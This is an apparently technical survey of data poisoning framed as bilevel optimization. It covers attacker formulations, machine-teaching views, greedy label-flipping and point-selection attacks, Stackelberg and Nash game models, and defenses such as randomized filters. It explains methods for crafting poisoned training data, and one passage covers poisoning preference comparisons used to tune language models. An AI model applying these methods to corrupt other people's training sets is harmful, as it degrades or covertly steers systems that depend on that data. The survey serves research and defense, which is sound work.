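# Data poisoning as bilevel optimization: formulations, solvers and guarantees

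## The attacker's problem and the training problem inside it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model serves the attacker's aim. This is possible because developers gather much of their data from people they do not know. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a passive route, in which an outsider puts corrupted files on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them, and an active one, in which the outsider sends corrupted samples directly to a spam filter or a chatbot that learns from its users.

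An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible with a few examples has to solve an optimization problem. The attacker controls data but not the model, and the damage depends on how the model behaves after someone else has trained it. The training problem is therefore a constraint in the attacker's problem, and an optimization problem with this structure is called bilevel.

### Training as minimization

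Supervised training starts from examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each a list of features $x_i$ with a label or numerical response $y_i$. A model with parameters $w$ turns features into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from $y_i$. The learner, meaning whoever trains the model, adds up the losses over a dataset $D$ and looks for the parameters with the smallest total:

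$$w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D, w), \qquad L(D, w) = \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Many learners also add a regularization term such as $\lambda\|w\|^2$, which penalizes large parameters.

In a simple example, the model has one parameter, $w$, and predicts $wx$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, and the clean data are the points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The training loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12(2w-2)^2 = 2.5(w-1)^2$, so training gives $w = 1$, which fits both points exactly.

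The gradient of the training loss is the vector of its first derivatives with respect to the parameters, which in this example is $5(w-1)$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and describes the curvature of the loss; here it is 5 everywhere. The optimality condition for unconstrained training is that the gradient equals zero. If the learner constrains the parameters, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace this condition, adding terms for the constraints that bind. If the loss is convex, a zero gradient guarantees that the learner has reached a minimum. Otherwise, the learner may be at a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero.

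Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two-class problems, has the same ingredients at a realistic size. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, derive the gradient and Hessian of its regularized loss:

$$X^\top(m - y) + 2\lambda w \qquad \text{and} \qquad X^\top \Gamma X + 2\lambda I.$$

The rows of $X$ are the examples, $m$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $m_i(1-m_i)$. These entries are nonnegative, so the curvature is at least $2\lambda$ in every direction. The loss therefore has exactly one minimizer, which is the only point where the gradient is zero.

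### The bilevel problem

Write $D_c$ for the clean training data, $D_p$ for the poisoned points and $D_e$ for the clean data on which the attacker measures damage. An attacker who wants the model to do badly on clean data faces

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; L(D_e, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_c \cup D_p, w).$$

The maximization over $D_p$ is the outer problem and the minimization over $w$ is the inner problem. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the poisoned sets the attacker can choose. Any regularization belongs only to the inner problem, because it is part of how the learner trains and not part of how the attacker measures damage. The outer loss depends on $D_p$ only through $w^*$.

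Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, describe this as a leader-follower problem. The attacker, as leader, chooses data, and the regression, as follower, is fitted to it. The leader can use only parameters that are optimal for the follower. The outer objective is the squared error on the clean data, and the inner problem fits a ridge regression (linear regression with the penalty above) to the mixed data.

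The one-parameter example has the same shape without the penalty. Add one poison point $(x, y)$ and the gradient of the training loss becomes $(5 + x^2)w - (5 + xy)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{5 + xy}{5 + x^2}, \qquad L(D_c, w^*) = 2.5\,(w^* - 1)^2.$$

The poison $(1,-1)$ moves $w$ from 1 to 2/3. Predictions at the two clean points fall from 1 and 2 to 2/3 and 4/3, and the clean loss rises from 0 to 0.278. At $w=1$, the clean points contribute nothing to the gradient and the poison contributes 2. The Hessian with the poison included is 6, and the loss is quadratic, so the new minimum is exactly 2/6 below the old one. A point on the clean line, such as $(3,3)$, contributes nothing to the gradient at $w=1$, so adding it instead of the poison would leave $w$ unchanged.

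Even this outer problem has poor local maxima. With the label fixed at $y=-1$ and $x$ confined to the interval from $-2$ to 2, the clean loss is 1.111 at $x=2$ and 0.123 at $x=-2$. It is zero at $x=-1$ and $x=0$, with a bump about 0.006 high between them. An attacker who starts on the bump and moves only uphill, in small steps, will stay there.

The inner problem in the example has one solution for every poison, because $5+x^2$ is always positive. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues point out that ridge regression has the same property, so they don't have to specify which solution the learner reaches. When several parameter vectors minimize the training loss equally well, the bilevel problem is ambiguous without that choice. An optimistic formulation assumes the learner reaches the solution that is best for the attacker, and a pessimistic formulation assumes the worst. *Towards Poisoning of Deep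 Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) takes the practical approach of evaluating the outer objective at whichever solution the training procedure found.

### The choices that fix an instance

The formula above describes an indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker tries to lower accuracy on test data in general. In an instance-targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause wrong predictions on particular test inputs while leaving other predictions unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model responds to a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and then adds the trigger to inputs at test time. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) formulates all three as bilevel problems with the same inner problem and different outer objectives.

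An attacker can add points or change existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider adding points the more realistic threat, because changing existing data requires breaking into the learner's database. Some work still allows changes, such as *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), in which the attacker perturbs the responses of real data points within a total budget. Changing a point can do much more harm than adding one. In the small example, adding $(2,-2)$ gives $w = 1/9$ and a clean loss of 1.98, whereas relabelling $(2,2)$ as $(2,-2)$ gives $w = -0.6$ and a loss of 6.4 on the original data, because the clean point is no longer used in training.

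Attackers also differ in which part of an example they control. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both. A label-flipping attack changes the labels and leaves the features alone. A clean-label attack changes the features and leaves the labels alone, which matters when a human checks the labels. Costa and colleagues fix the labels or responses of the added points in advance and optimize their features, as do Guedes-Ayala and colleagues.

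The poison must be bounded. If the attacker in the small example sets $x=1$ and can choose any $y$, then $w = (5+y)/6$ and the clean loss grows without limit as $y$ falls. Both regression papers scale numerical features to between 0 and 1 and restrict the poison to the same range. For a categorical feature, such as the neighbourhood of a house, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also require each poisoned point to belong to exactly one category. Costa and colleagues relax the constraints by treating whole-number scores as continuous, so an optimal point may be one that nobody could submit. Because this only adds feasible points, the optimal clean loss is an upper bound on what realizable points could achieve.

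The budget is usually a number of points. Lu and colleagues define the poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$ as the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points. The share of poison in the mixed set is then $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$: the single poison above has $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and makes up a third of the data. Costa and colleagues count in the same way. They computed attacks on eight datasets with a solver that finds local optima, and the mean drop in test accuracy over five random splits varied widely. Four of the datasets give the range:

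| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ = 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer diagnosis) | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.099 |
| Banknote (counterfeit detection) | 0.132 | 0.176 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| Spambase (spam filtering) | 0.260 | 0.267 | 0.265 | 0.267 |
| Smarket (stock index direction) | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A 5% budget therefore does minor damage on one dataset and severe damage on another. The Smarket row is not evidence of robustness, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and had little accuracy to lose.

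The attacker must also choose the data and the loss that measure the damage, and the Spambase row illustrates why this choice matters. Costa and colleagues maximize the loss on the clean training data. On Spambase that loss kept rising, from about 908 at the smallest budget to 998 at the largest, while test accuracy hardly moved after the first 5%. Logistic loss changes whenever a predicted probability changes, but accuracy changes only when a probability crosses one half, and here the loss was measured on training data and the accuracy on test data. Lu and colleagues and Muñoz-González and colleagues maximize the loss on a separate validation set, which the learner does not train on, and then report the error on a third set, the test data. They need the third set because the attacker has tuned the poison to the validation set, so the error there is a biased estimate of the true error.

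An attacker could in principle optimize directly against the test data, but few attackers have access to it. Lu and colleagues reserve the term "perfect knowledge" for an attacker who does. The attacker they study knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test set, and they also describe a weaker attacker who has only the training data. Muñoz-González and colleagues use "perfect knowledge" differently, for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its trained parameters.

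An attacker who knows less can substitute similar data for the real training set, or a surrogate model for the real one. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested surrogate models on spam and ransomware detection. Points optimized against one linear classifier did about as much damage to another linear classifier, but less to a small neural network. Points optimized against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Results that assume the attacker has full knowledge are therefore best read as worst cases.

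### The cost of one evaluation

In the one-parameter example, a formula gives $w^*$, so the attacker never has to train anything. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker has to train a model on each candidate $D_p$ to find out how much damage it would do, and a search goes through many candidates. Suppose the poison is one image of 28 by 28 pixels. Estimating the slope of the outer objective by changing one pixel at a time takes 785 training runs for a single step, one for the unchanged image and one for each pixel. Muñoz-González and colleagues dismiss this sort of black-box search as too demanding. Most attacks instead use the hypergradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the poisoned data, taken through training. It removes the need for a run per pixel, but the model still has to be retrained as the poison changes. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017)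 say this repeated retraining is why gradient-based poisoning takes far more computation than gradient-based attacks on a finished model.

How much the inner training problem slows the attack depends on the model. Costa and colleagues trained a logistic regression on clean data in at most 0.1 seconds on average. Their attack replaces the inner problem with the equation that sets its gradient to zero, then solves for the poison and the parameters together. Including five random starts, it took under a second on seven of the eight datasets and between 8 and 68 seconds on Spambase, which has 57 features and the largest training set. For neural networks, attackers settle for less than a full training run. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) takes the formulation for its poisoning experiment from Lu and colleagues, and updates the classifier 20 times for each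 attacker update.

### Where the formulation came from

Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010, when researchers misled malware signature generators, spam filters and detectors of unusual network traffic. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the nested optimization problem, though it doesn't use the word "bilevel". A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The attacker adds one point with a fixed label and chooses its features to maximize the SVM's loss on a validation set. Biggio and colleagues required the SVM's KKT optimality conditions to keep holding as the point moved, differentiated those conditions to find the direction in which validation loss rose, took a small step and recomputed the SVM. The loss had no upper limit for a linear SVM, so they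 limited how far the point could be from the data. They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images, starting from a copied image with its label flipped. In the runs they showed, one optimized point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the flipped label alone caused. Results varied a good deal between random samples, as expected with so few images. Biggio and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker may not control the labels, since users of a spam filter label their own mail. In 2015, Mei and Zhu treated the same nested structure as a case of machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data that lead a learner to a chosen model.

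## Poisoning as machine teaching

Machine teaching is the reverse of ordinary machine learning, in which someone supplies data and the learner looks for a model. A teacher starts with a target model, knows which algorithm the learner uses, and designs a training set that makes the learner arrive at the target. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much data this can save, using a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, with one label below it and another above. To get within 0.001 of the threshold, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. If it can choose which points to have labelled, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher needs only two examples, one on each side of the threshold and no farther apart than the permitted error, however small that error is.

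Machine teaching is worth doing only when training data are the only way to reach the learner, since the teacher already knows the target. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can't copy a classification of rocks into a student's head and has to choose samples instead. A poisoning attacker likewise knows the target but can reach the learner only through training data.

### The teaching dimension

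The teaching dimension of a model is the size of the smallest training set from which the learner arrives at only that model. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate it with the integers 1 to 10 and eleven classifiers, one for each threshold from 1 to 11. A classifier outputs −1 below its threshold and 1 from the threshold upward, and the learner keeps every classifier that agrees with the data. To teach threshold 9, the teacher supplies 8 with label −1 and 9 with label 1, which leaves only that threshold. The point 8 alone would leave thresholds 9, 10 and 11, and the point 9 alone would leave 1 to 9, so the teaching dimension is two. For thresholds 1 and 11 it is one. For example, the single point 10 with label −1 leaves only threshold 11.

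The number of examples needed depends on the learner as much as on the model. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite training set narrows this learner down to one classifier, so the teaching dimension is infinite. An SVM puts the threshold midway between the two closest points with opposite labels, so two points are enough to teach it an exact threshold. Liu and Zhu also worked out the teaching dimension for learners that minimize a regularized loss. Ridge regression without an intercept needs one example, however many parameters it has. An SVM without an intercept and with penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ needs $\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2$ examples, rounded up, to learn the exact parameters $w^\dagger$, so stronger regularization increases the number of examples the teacher must supply.

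These numbers don't give an attacker's poisoning budget, because they are derived for an empty training set and a free choice of examples. In the one-parameter regression of the previous section, training on the point $(1,-1)$ alone gives $w=-1$. Adding that point to the two clean points only moves $w$ from 1 to 2/3.

### Risk plus effort

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, cast the attacker as the teacher. The attacker turns the original data $D_0$ into a dataset $D$, chosen from a set $\mathcal{D}$ of allowed datasets, by solving

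$$\min_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; R_A(w^*) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D, w).$$

The attacker's risk $R_A$ measures how far the trained model $w^*$ falls short of the attacker's goal. If the attacker has a target model $w^\dagger$, the risk can be $\tfrac12\|w^*-w^\dagger\|^2$. The effort $E_A$ measures how much the data have changed and is a proxy for the chance of detection.

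If the learner's problem is convex and regular, Mei and Zhu can replace it with its KKT conditions, which leaves a single-level optimization problem. Their solver alternates between moving the data a small step in the direction that lowers the attacker's objective, while keeping them inside $\mathcal{D}$, and retraining the model. Computing that direction requires the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the data, which implicit differentiation provides. The method works only on data that can vary continuously, so it can alter features or numerical responses but not class labels.

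The formula adds risk and effort, whereas the attacks in the previous section fixed a budget. In the one-parameter regression, suppose the attacker can alter the responses of the clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and wants $w=0$. Let the risk be $\tfrac12 w^2$ and the effort be $\tfrac{\eta}{2}$ times the sum of squared changes. The best attack then gives $w = 5\eta/(1+5\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it lowers the responses by 2/3 and 4/3, and $w$ stops at 1/3 because lowering it further would increase the effort by more than it reduced the risk. Minimizing the risk alone, with the sum of squared changes limited to 20/9, gives the same attack.

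This correspondence can fail when the attacker's problem isn't convex. Suppose the risk is 10 with no poison, 9 with one poisoned point and 5 with two. One point is the best attack under a budget of one, but no penalty per point makes it the best penalized attack, because the penalty would have to be at most 1 for one point to beat none and at least 4 for one to beat two. The budget is also easier to interpret, since 5% of the data means much the same thing on any dataset, while $\eta$ weighs distances in parameters against distances in data. The penalty formula can still express a budget if the effort is zero within the budget and infinite beyond it. Setting $R_A$ to minus the loss on clean data then gives the indiscriminate attack.

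Zhu and colleagues list another version, in which the teacher minimizes the cost subject to a limit on the risk. The teaching dimension has this form, with the number of examples as the cost. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, apply this version to learners trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs, a common way of adjusting language models. Their attacker adds as few comparisons as possible while bringing the learner's behaviour within a set distance of a target. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed.

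### Wine, spam and a frozen lake

Mei and Zhu tested the method on an SVM with data on 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured features and a label for high or low quality. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that mattered. They produced the target model by training a second SVM on labels that depended only on alcohol. The attacker could change features but not labels. The optimized attack reduced the risk to zero with an effort of 370, mostly by changing the alcohol values. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point that the target model would classify with a full margin, needed an effort of 515.

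The logistic regression experiment used the 4,601 emails in Spambase and an attacker who wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The target model was trained on a copy of the data with the frequency of "credit" set to zero. Giving the learner that copy would have required an effort of 390. The optimized attack required 232 and worked by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in legitimate mail.

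These reductions of 28% and 41% are relative to crude baselines, so they don't show how close the attacks came to the minimum possible. The attacker could also alter every example in the training set, which is a much stronger position than adding a few percent of new points. Success meant matching a set of parameters, and a filter that ignores "credit" may be nearly as accurate as before, so the experiments provide little evidence about indiscriminate damage.

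Mei and Zhu illustrated an attack on linear regression with the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 points has a slope of −0.1, or about one fewer frozen day per decade. The attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by altering the yearly counts until the slope was no longer negative. The fitted slope is a linear function of the counts, so Mei and Zhu could solve the problem with a formula instead of a gradient method.

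The best attack depends heavily on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack alters each count in proportion to its year's distance from the middle of the record. If the original slope is −0.1, this attack subtracts 5 days from the count for 1900, adds 5 to the count for 2000, and makes smaller changes in between. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, adding about 172 frozen days. Both attacks flatten the line. The single change has the smaller absolute total, 172 days against 255, but anyone who plotted the data would notice it. Effort is therefore a good proxy for detection only if it matches what defenders look for. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders work out which examples an optimal attack would alter and send those to human analysts.

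### Choosing points greedily

A gradient method can't decide which labels to flip or which documents to add from a pool. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, took up choices of this kind. The problems are NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves all of them exactly and quickly, but some have a structure that makes good approximate solutions easy to find. A function $f$ that assigns a value to each set of items is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it:

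$$f(A \cup \{z\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{z\}) - f(B) \qquad \text{for } A \subseteq B,\; z \notin B.$$

A set function is monotone if adding an item never lowers its value. The greedy method repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain per unit of cost among those that still fit the budget, until none fit.

One of their attacks targets a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The attacker adds positively labelled examples from a pool and tries to change as many predictions as possible. A prediction flips from negative to positive if at least one added example is closer to the input than every original example. The set of flipped inputs is the union of the sets that the added examples would flip individually. Where those sets overlap, a second example flips fewer additional inputs than it would alone, which makes the objective submodular.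 This reduction is exact because the classifier has no parameters to fit.

On images of handwritten ones and sevens, with ones as the positive class, the attacker added 40 images, less than 1% of the training data. All 40 were sevens labeled "one", spread across the region where sevens lie. In Mei and Zhu's plots, roughly 4% of validation predictions changed. On hotel reviews, 40 additions made up about 2% of the training data and changed roughly 14% of predictions. Random choices from the same pools changed far fewer predictions.

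The other attack flips labels to push a classifier toward a target model. Mei and Zhu define the gain from a flip as the amount by which it lowers the target model's loss on the training data. These gains add up, so the attacker faces a knapsack problem of choosing the flips with the largest total gain within a budget. This formulation omits retraining, so the target may fit the altered labels well while another model fits them better. Mei and Zhu acknowledge in a footnote that their loss only encourages the learner toward the target. The attack still worked in their experiment on 699 breast cancer cases, where they gave each label a random flipping cost between 1 and 10 and tried to reverse the sign of one feature's weight. The budget of 700 was about 18% of the expected cost of flipping every label. For both logistic regression and an SVM, the weight approached its target much faster than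 under random flipping, and the other weights kept their signs and moved by at most 0.2.

Mei and Zhu state that the greedy method achieves at least $1-1/\sqrt{e}$, or 39%, of the best possible gain. They cite a theorem from Lin and Bilmes (2010), in *Multi-document Summarization via Budgeted Maximization of Submodular Functions*, which requires a monotone submodular function that is zero for the empty set. The theorem applies to a modified method, which compares the greedy selection with the best single item that fits the budget and keeps the better of the two. Mei and Zhu's description of the algorithm omits this comparison. An example from Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint*, shows why the comparison is needed. Let the budget be 1, and let one item have gain 1 and cost 1, and another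 gain 0.02 and cost 0.01. The plain method takes the small item first because it has the higher ratio of gain to cost. The large item then no longer fits the budget, so the method ends with 2% of the best possible gain. Shrinking the small item's gain and cost in proportion drives this percentage toward zero.

When all items have the same cost, as in the digit and hotel-review attacks, the plain method guarantees $1-1/e$, or 63%. For unequal costs, Tang and colleagues repaired a flawed earlier proof of the 39% figure and raised the guarantee to 40.5%. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) cites later work that puts the modified method's true worst case between 42.7% and 46.2%. For label flipping, however, all these percentages refer to the target model's loss and do not limit how far the retrained model ends up from the target.

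### How far the premises hold

Mei and Zhu call their continuous attacks optimal. This is true of the Lake Mendota attack, and they report a proof that their SVM attack problem is convex. For logistic regression, a gradient method guarantees only a point where small changes to the data no longer help, and Costa and colleagues note that Mei and Zhu did not certify global optimality there. A convex training problem doesn't guarantee a globally optimal attack, because the learner's optimality condition multiplies altered features by parameters, and the attacker solves for both.

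The reported risk of zero is a reason for caution. If the trained model matched the target exactly, a small step back toward the original data would reduce the effort in proportion to the step, while the risk would grow only with the square of the step. The attacker would therefore gain by stepping back, just as the attacker in the one-parameter example gained by stopping at 1/3. So either the risk was only close to zero, or the solver changed the data more than the best trade-off required.

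The framework also assumes that the attacker knows the learner exactly, which Mei and Zhu call a strong assumption and a starting point. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of a small mistake with a teacher who wants a one-parameter ridge regression to learn $w=1$. Believing the regularization weight is 1, the teacher supplies the single point $(1,2)$, but the true weight is 2 and the learner arrives at $w=2/3$. An attacker who wants a specific model would fail with an error of this size, but one who only wants to do damage can tolerate it. This fits the earlier finding that poison optimized against one linear classifier also harmed another. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) relax the related assumption that the learner applies its own rules without mistakes. Their teacher settles for a training set that is likely to produce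 an approximately correct model.

Finally, the learner in Mei and Zhu's formula trains on whatever data it receives. In the ridge example, a learner that knew about the teacher's mistake could replace $(1,2)$ with $(1,3)$ and learn $w=1$. This works only if the learner is right about the teacher. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how systems learn from human feedback, warns that a wrong assumption about the teacher's behavior can cancel the benefit.

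Much of the theory about learners who expect to be taught assumes that both sides want the lesson to succeed. For example, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) studies a teacher and learner who cooperate but are not allowed to agree on a secret code. It proves that, for finite classes of models, they never need more examples than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. A poisoning victim has no reason to cooperate. If it expects an attack, it can discard suspicious points or change its training objective, so the attacker can't treat the inner problem as fixed when choosing data.

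## Poisoning as a game between attacker and learner

Whether the attacker can treat the learner's training as fixed depends on who commits first, what each side knows about the other, and how much their goals conflict. Game theory has standard models for these situations.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and chooses its own best response. The leader anticipates that response and picks the action with the best outcome for itself. The resulting pair of action and response is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Lu and colleagues describe the bilevel poisoning problem as such a game, with the attacker as leader and the learner as follower. The learner doesn't need information about the game, because its best response is to minimize the training loss as usual.

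When the players move simultaneously, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its own action alone. This can differ greatly from the solution in which the attacker leads. In the previous section's example, an attacker who wanted $w=0$ and weighed effort with $\eta=0.1$ altered two responses and stopped at $w=1/3$, where risk and effort add up to 1/6. That attacker was a leader, because it accounted for the learner's retraining. If the attacker instead treats $w$ as fixed, changing the data takes effort and gains nothing, so the attacker leaves the data alone and the learner arrives at $w=1$. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and there the attacker's risk and effort add up to 1/2.

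If the attacker has a budget instead of an effort penalty, the Nash equilibrium is almost uninformative, because any allowed poisoned set, even a harmless one, forms an equilibrium with the model trained on it. The clean loss $L(D_e, w)$ doesn't depend directly on the poisoned data, so for a fixed $w$ every poisoned set is equally good for the attacker.

### Why plain gradient steps fail

The simplest two-player algorithm alternates between a gradient step by the attacker on the poisoned data, with $w$ fixed, and one by the learner on $w$, with the data fixed. In the example with an effort penalty, the penalty is the only term in the attacker's objective that depends directly on the data, so the attacker's steps shrink the changes to zero and the algorithm converges to the Nash equilibrium. With a budget instead, the attacker's gradient is zero from the start and the poisoned data never change.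 Lu and colleagues give this as the reason that plain gradient descent ascent fails on the bilevel problem.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) explains the difference in terms of derivatives. In simultaneous play, each player follows the partial derivative of its own objective. A leader follows the total derivative, which treats the follower's action as a function of the leader's. If the attacker controls one feature $x$ of one poisoned point, the total derivative is

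$$\frac{d}{dx} L(D_e, w^*(x)) = \frac{\partial L(D_e, w^*)}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw^*}{dx}.$$

For the poison $(1,-1)$ in the first section, with its label fixed, the partial derivative with respect to $x$ is zero. But $w^* = (5-x)/(5+x^2)$ falls at a rate of 7/18 as $x$ increases from 1, and the clean loss has slope $-5/3$ in $w$. The total derivative is therefore about 0.65, so the attacker should increase $x$. For large models, the hard part is estimating the response term $dw^*/dx$. Algorithms such as total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which Lu and colleagues use on neural networks, are designed to do this.

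### Aims that are not exact opposites

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Bilevel poisoning is not zero-sum, because the attacker maximizes the loss on clean data while the learner minimizes the loss on the mixed data. It becomes zero-sum if the attacker maximizes the training loss instead:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \min_w \; L(D_c \cup D_p, w).$$

This problem is easier because the poison now appears directly in the attacker's objective, and that objective has zero slope in $w$ at the trained model. When the minimizer is unique, the response term therefore disappears, and the attacker's gradient is the partial derivative with respect to the poison.

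The drawback of treating the game as zero-sum is that the attacker can raise the training loss without harming the model. In the one-parameter regression, the poison $(1,-1)$ gives a training loss of 1.67, of which 0.28 is on the clean data. The poison $(0,3)$ gives a training loss of 4.5, but the model predicts 0 at $x=0$ whatever $w$ is, so the learner keeps $w=1$ and the clean loss stays at zero. An attacker who treats the game as zero-sum would still choose $(0,3)$ over $(1,-1)$.

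Lu and colleagues compared the two objectives on the MNIST handwritten digits at a poisoning fraction of 3%. The clean-loss attack lowered test accuracy by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a small neural network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. The zero-sum attack lowered it by 0.02 points for logistic regression and slightly raised it for both networks. The zero-sum objective works better if the attacker can alter the whole training set, because no clean points remain for the model to fit. When Lu and colleagues perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the accuracy of a larger network fell from 95% to 17%. It fell only to 86% when perturbed images made up 80% of the training data. The zero-sum problem also gives an upper bound on the clean training loss, since the poison's loss can't be negative.

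Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, give two further arguments against the zero-sum version. First, both sides care about accuracy, for which the training loss is only a proxy. Second, an attacker who flips labels to maximize an SVM's loss would choose points far from the decision boundary. Those flips are easy to spot and do less damage than flips among the support vectors, the training points that determine the boundary.

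### When the defender commits first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the learner the leader. An email provider deploys a spam filter, and senders rewrite their messages in response, so the provider chooses the filter that will do best on the rewritten messages. The senders change future emails and not the training set, so this is not poisoning. The senders incur a penalty that grows with the square of the change. If their loss is also convex and they can reach any point in the feature space, each message has exactly one best rewrite in that space. Brückner and Scheffer could then replace the senders' problem with one equation per message.

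Brückner and Scheffer argue that a learner shouldn't rely on a Nash equilibrium unless it is unique and the senders also play it, knowing nothing about the filter when they act. Spammers can break the last condition by probing the filter with test messages. They also consider zero-sum models too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the same as wanting the filter to fail. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) kept the moves simultaneous but also allowed aims that are not exact opposites.

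Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 older emails from each of four collections and tested them on later emails. They counted how often one filter was significantly better than another. Their best Stackelberg filter beat an ordinary SVM 69 times and lost 6 times. It won 48 times and lost 9 times against a version that assumed senders wanted to maximize the learner's loss, and won 16 times and lost 14 times against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium. In these tests, modelling the senders' aims made much more difference than the order of play.

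In poisoning, the model is trained after the attacker has altered the data, so a defender who moves first can commit only to a rule for training or filtering. Bal and colleagues propose a training rule for SVMs that includes a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker finds the points that most influence the current model's boundary and flips the labels of a random half of them. The learner then takes a gradient step on the altered data. Bal and colleagues prove that this process converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. Near the equilibrium, the simulated attacker keeps choosing the same labels to flip.

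On a synthetic dataset with 25% of its labels flipped, Bal and colleagues' method reached 76.8% accuracy, against 71.7% for an ordinary SVM. On clean data the two were almost equal. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the method reached 86.4%, while RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same labels, reached 77.2%. Most of that gap came from using an SVM, since an ordinary SVM on RoBERTa's features scored 85.8%. In both experiments, Bal and colleagues chose the flipped labels in advance with the help of other models, so the results don't show how the method would fare against an attacker who responds to it.

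Lu and colleagues also reversed the order of play in their own MNIST attack. With the defender as leader, the accuracy losses for the three models shrank to 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47 points.

If a defender commits to a fixed filter, an attacker who knows the filter can design poison that passes it. Suppose the filter removes every point beyond a certain distance from the centre of the data. The attacker will place the poison just inside that distance. A tighter filter would catch that poison but also remove more genuine data.

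In a small example with two filters, no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. Distant poison does 10 units of damage if the defender uses a loose filter and none if the defender uses a tight one. Poison near the centre does 4 units in either case, and the tight filter adds 3 units of damage by removing genuine data. Against the loose filter, the attacker prefers distant poison, so the defender switches to the tight filter. The attacker then prefers poison near the centre, and the defender goes back to the loose filter.

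The defender can do better by choosing a filter at random, which is called a mixed strategy. An attacker who knows which filter is in use can cause a total loss of 10 with the loose filter and 7 with the tight one. If the defender uses the loose filter with probability 0.4, distant poison does $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ units of damage on average, the same as nearby poison. The tight filter adds a loss of 3 whenever it is used, so the expected total loss is $4 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5.8$. The defender can reveal the probabilities but must keep the draw secret.

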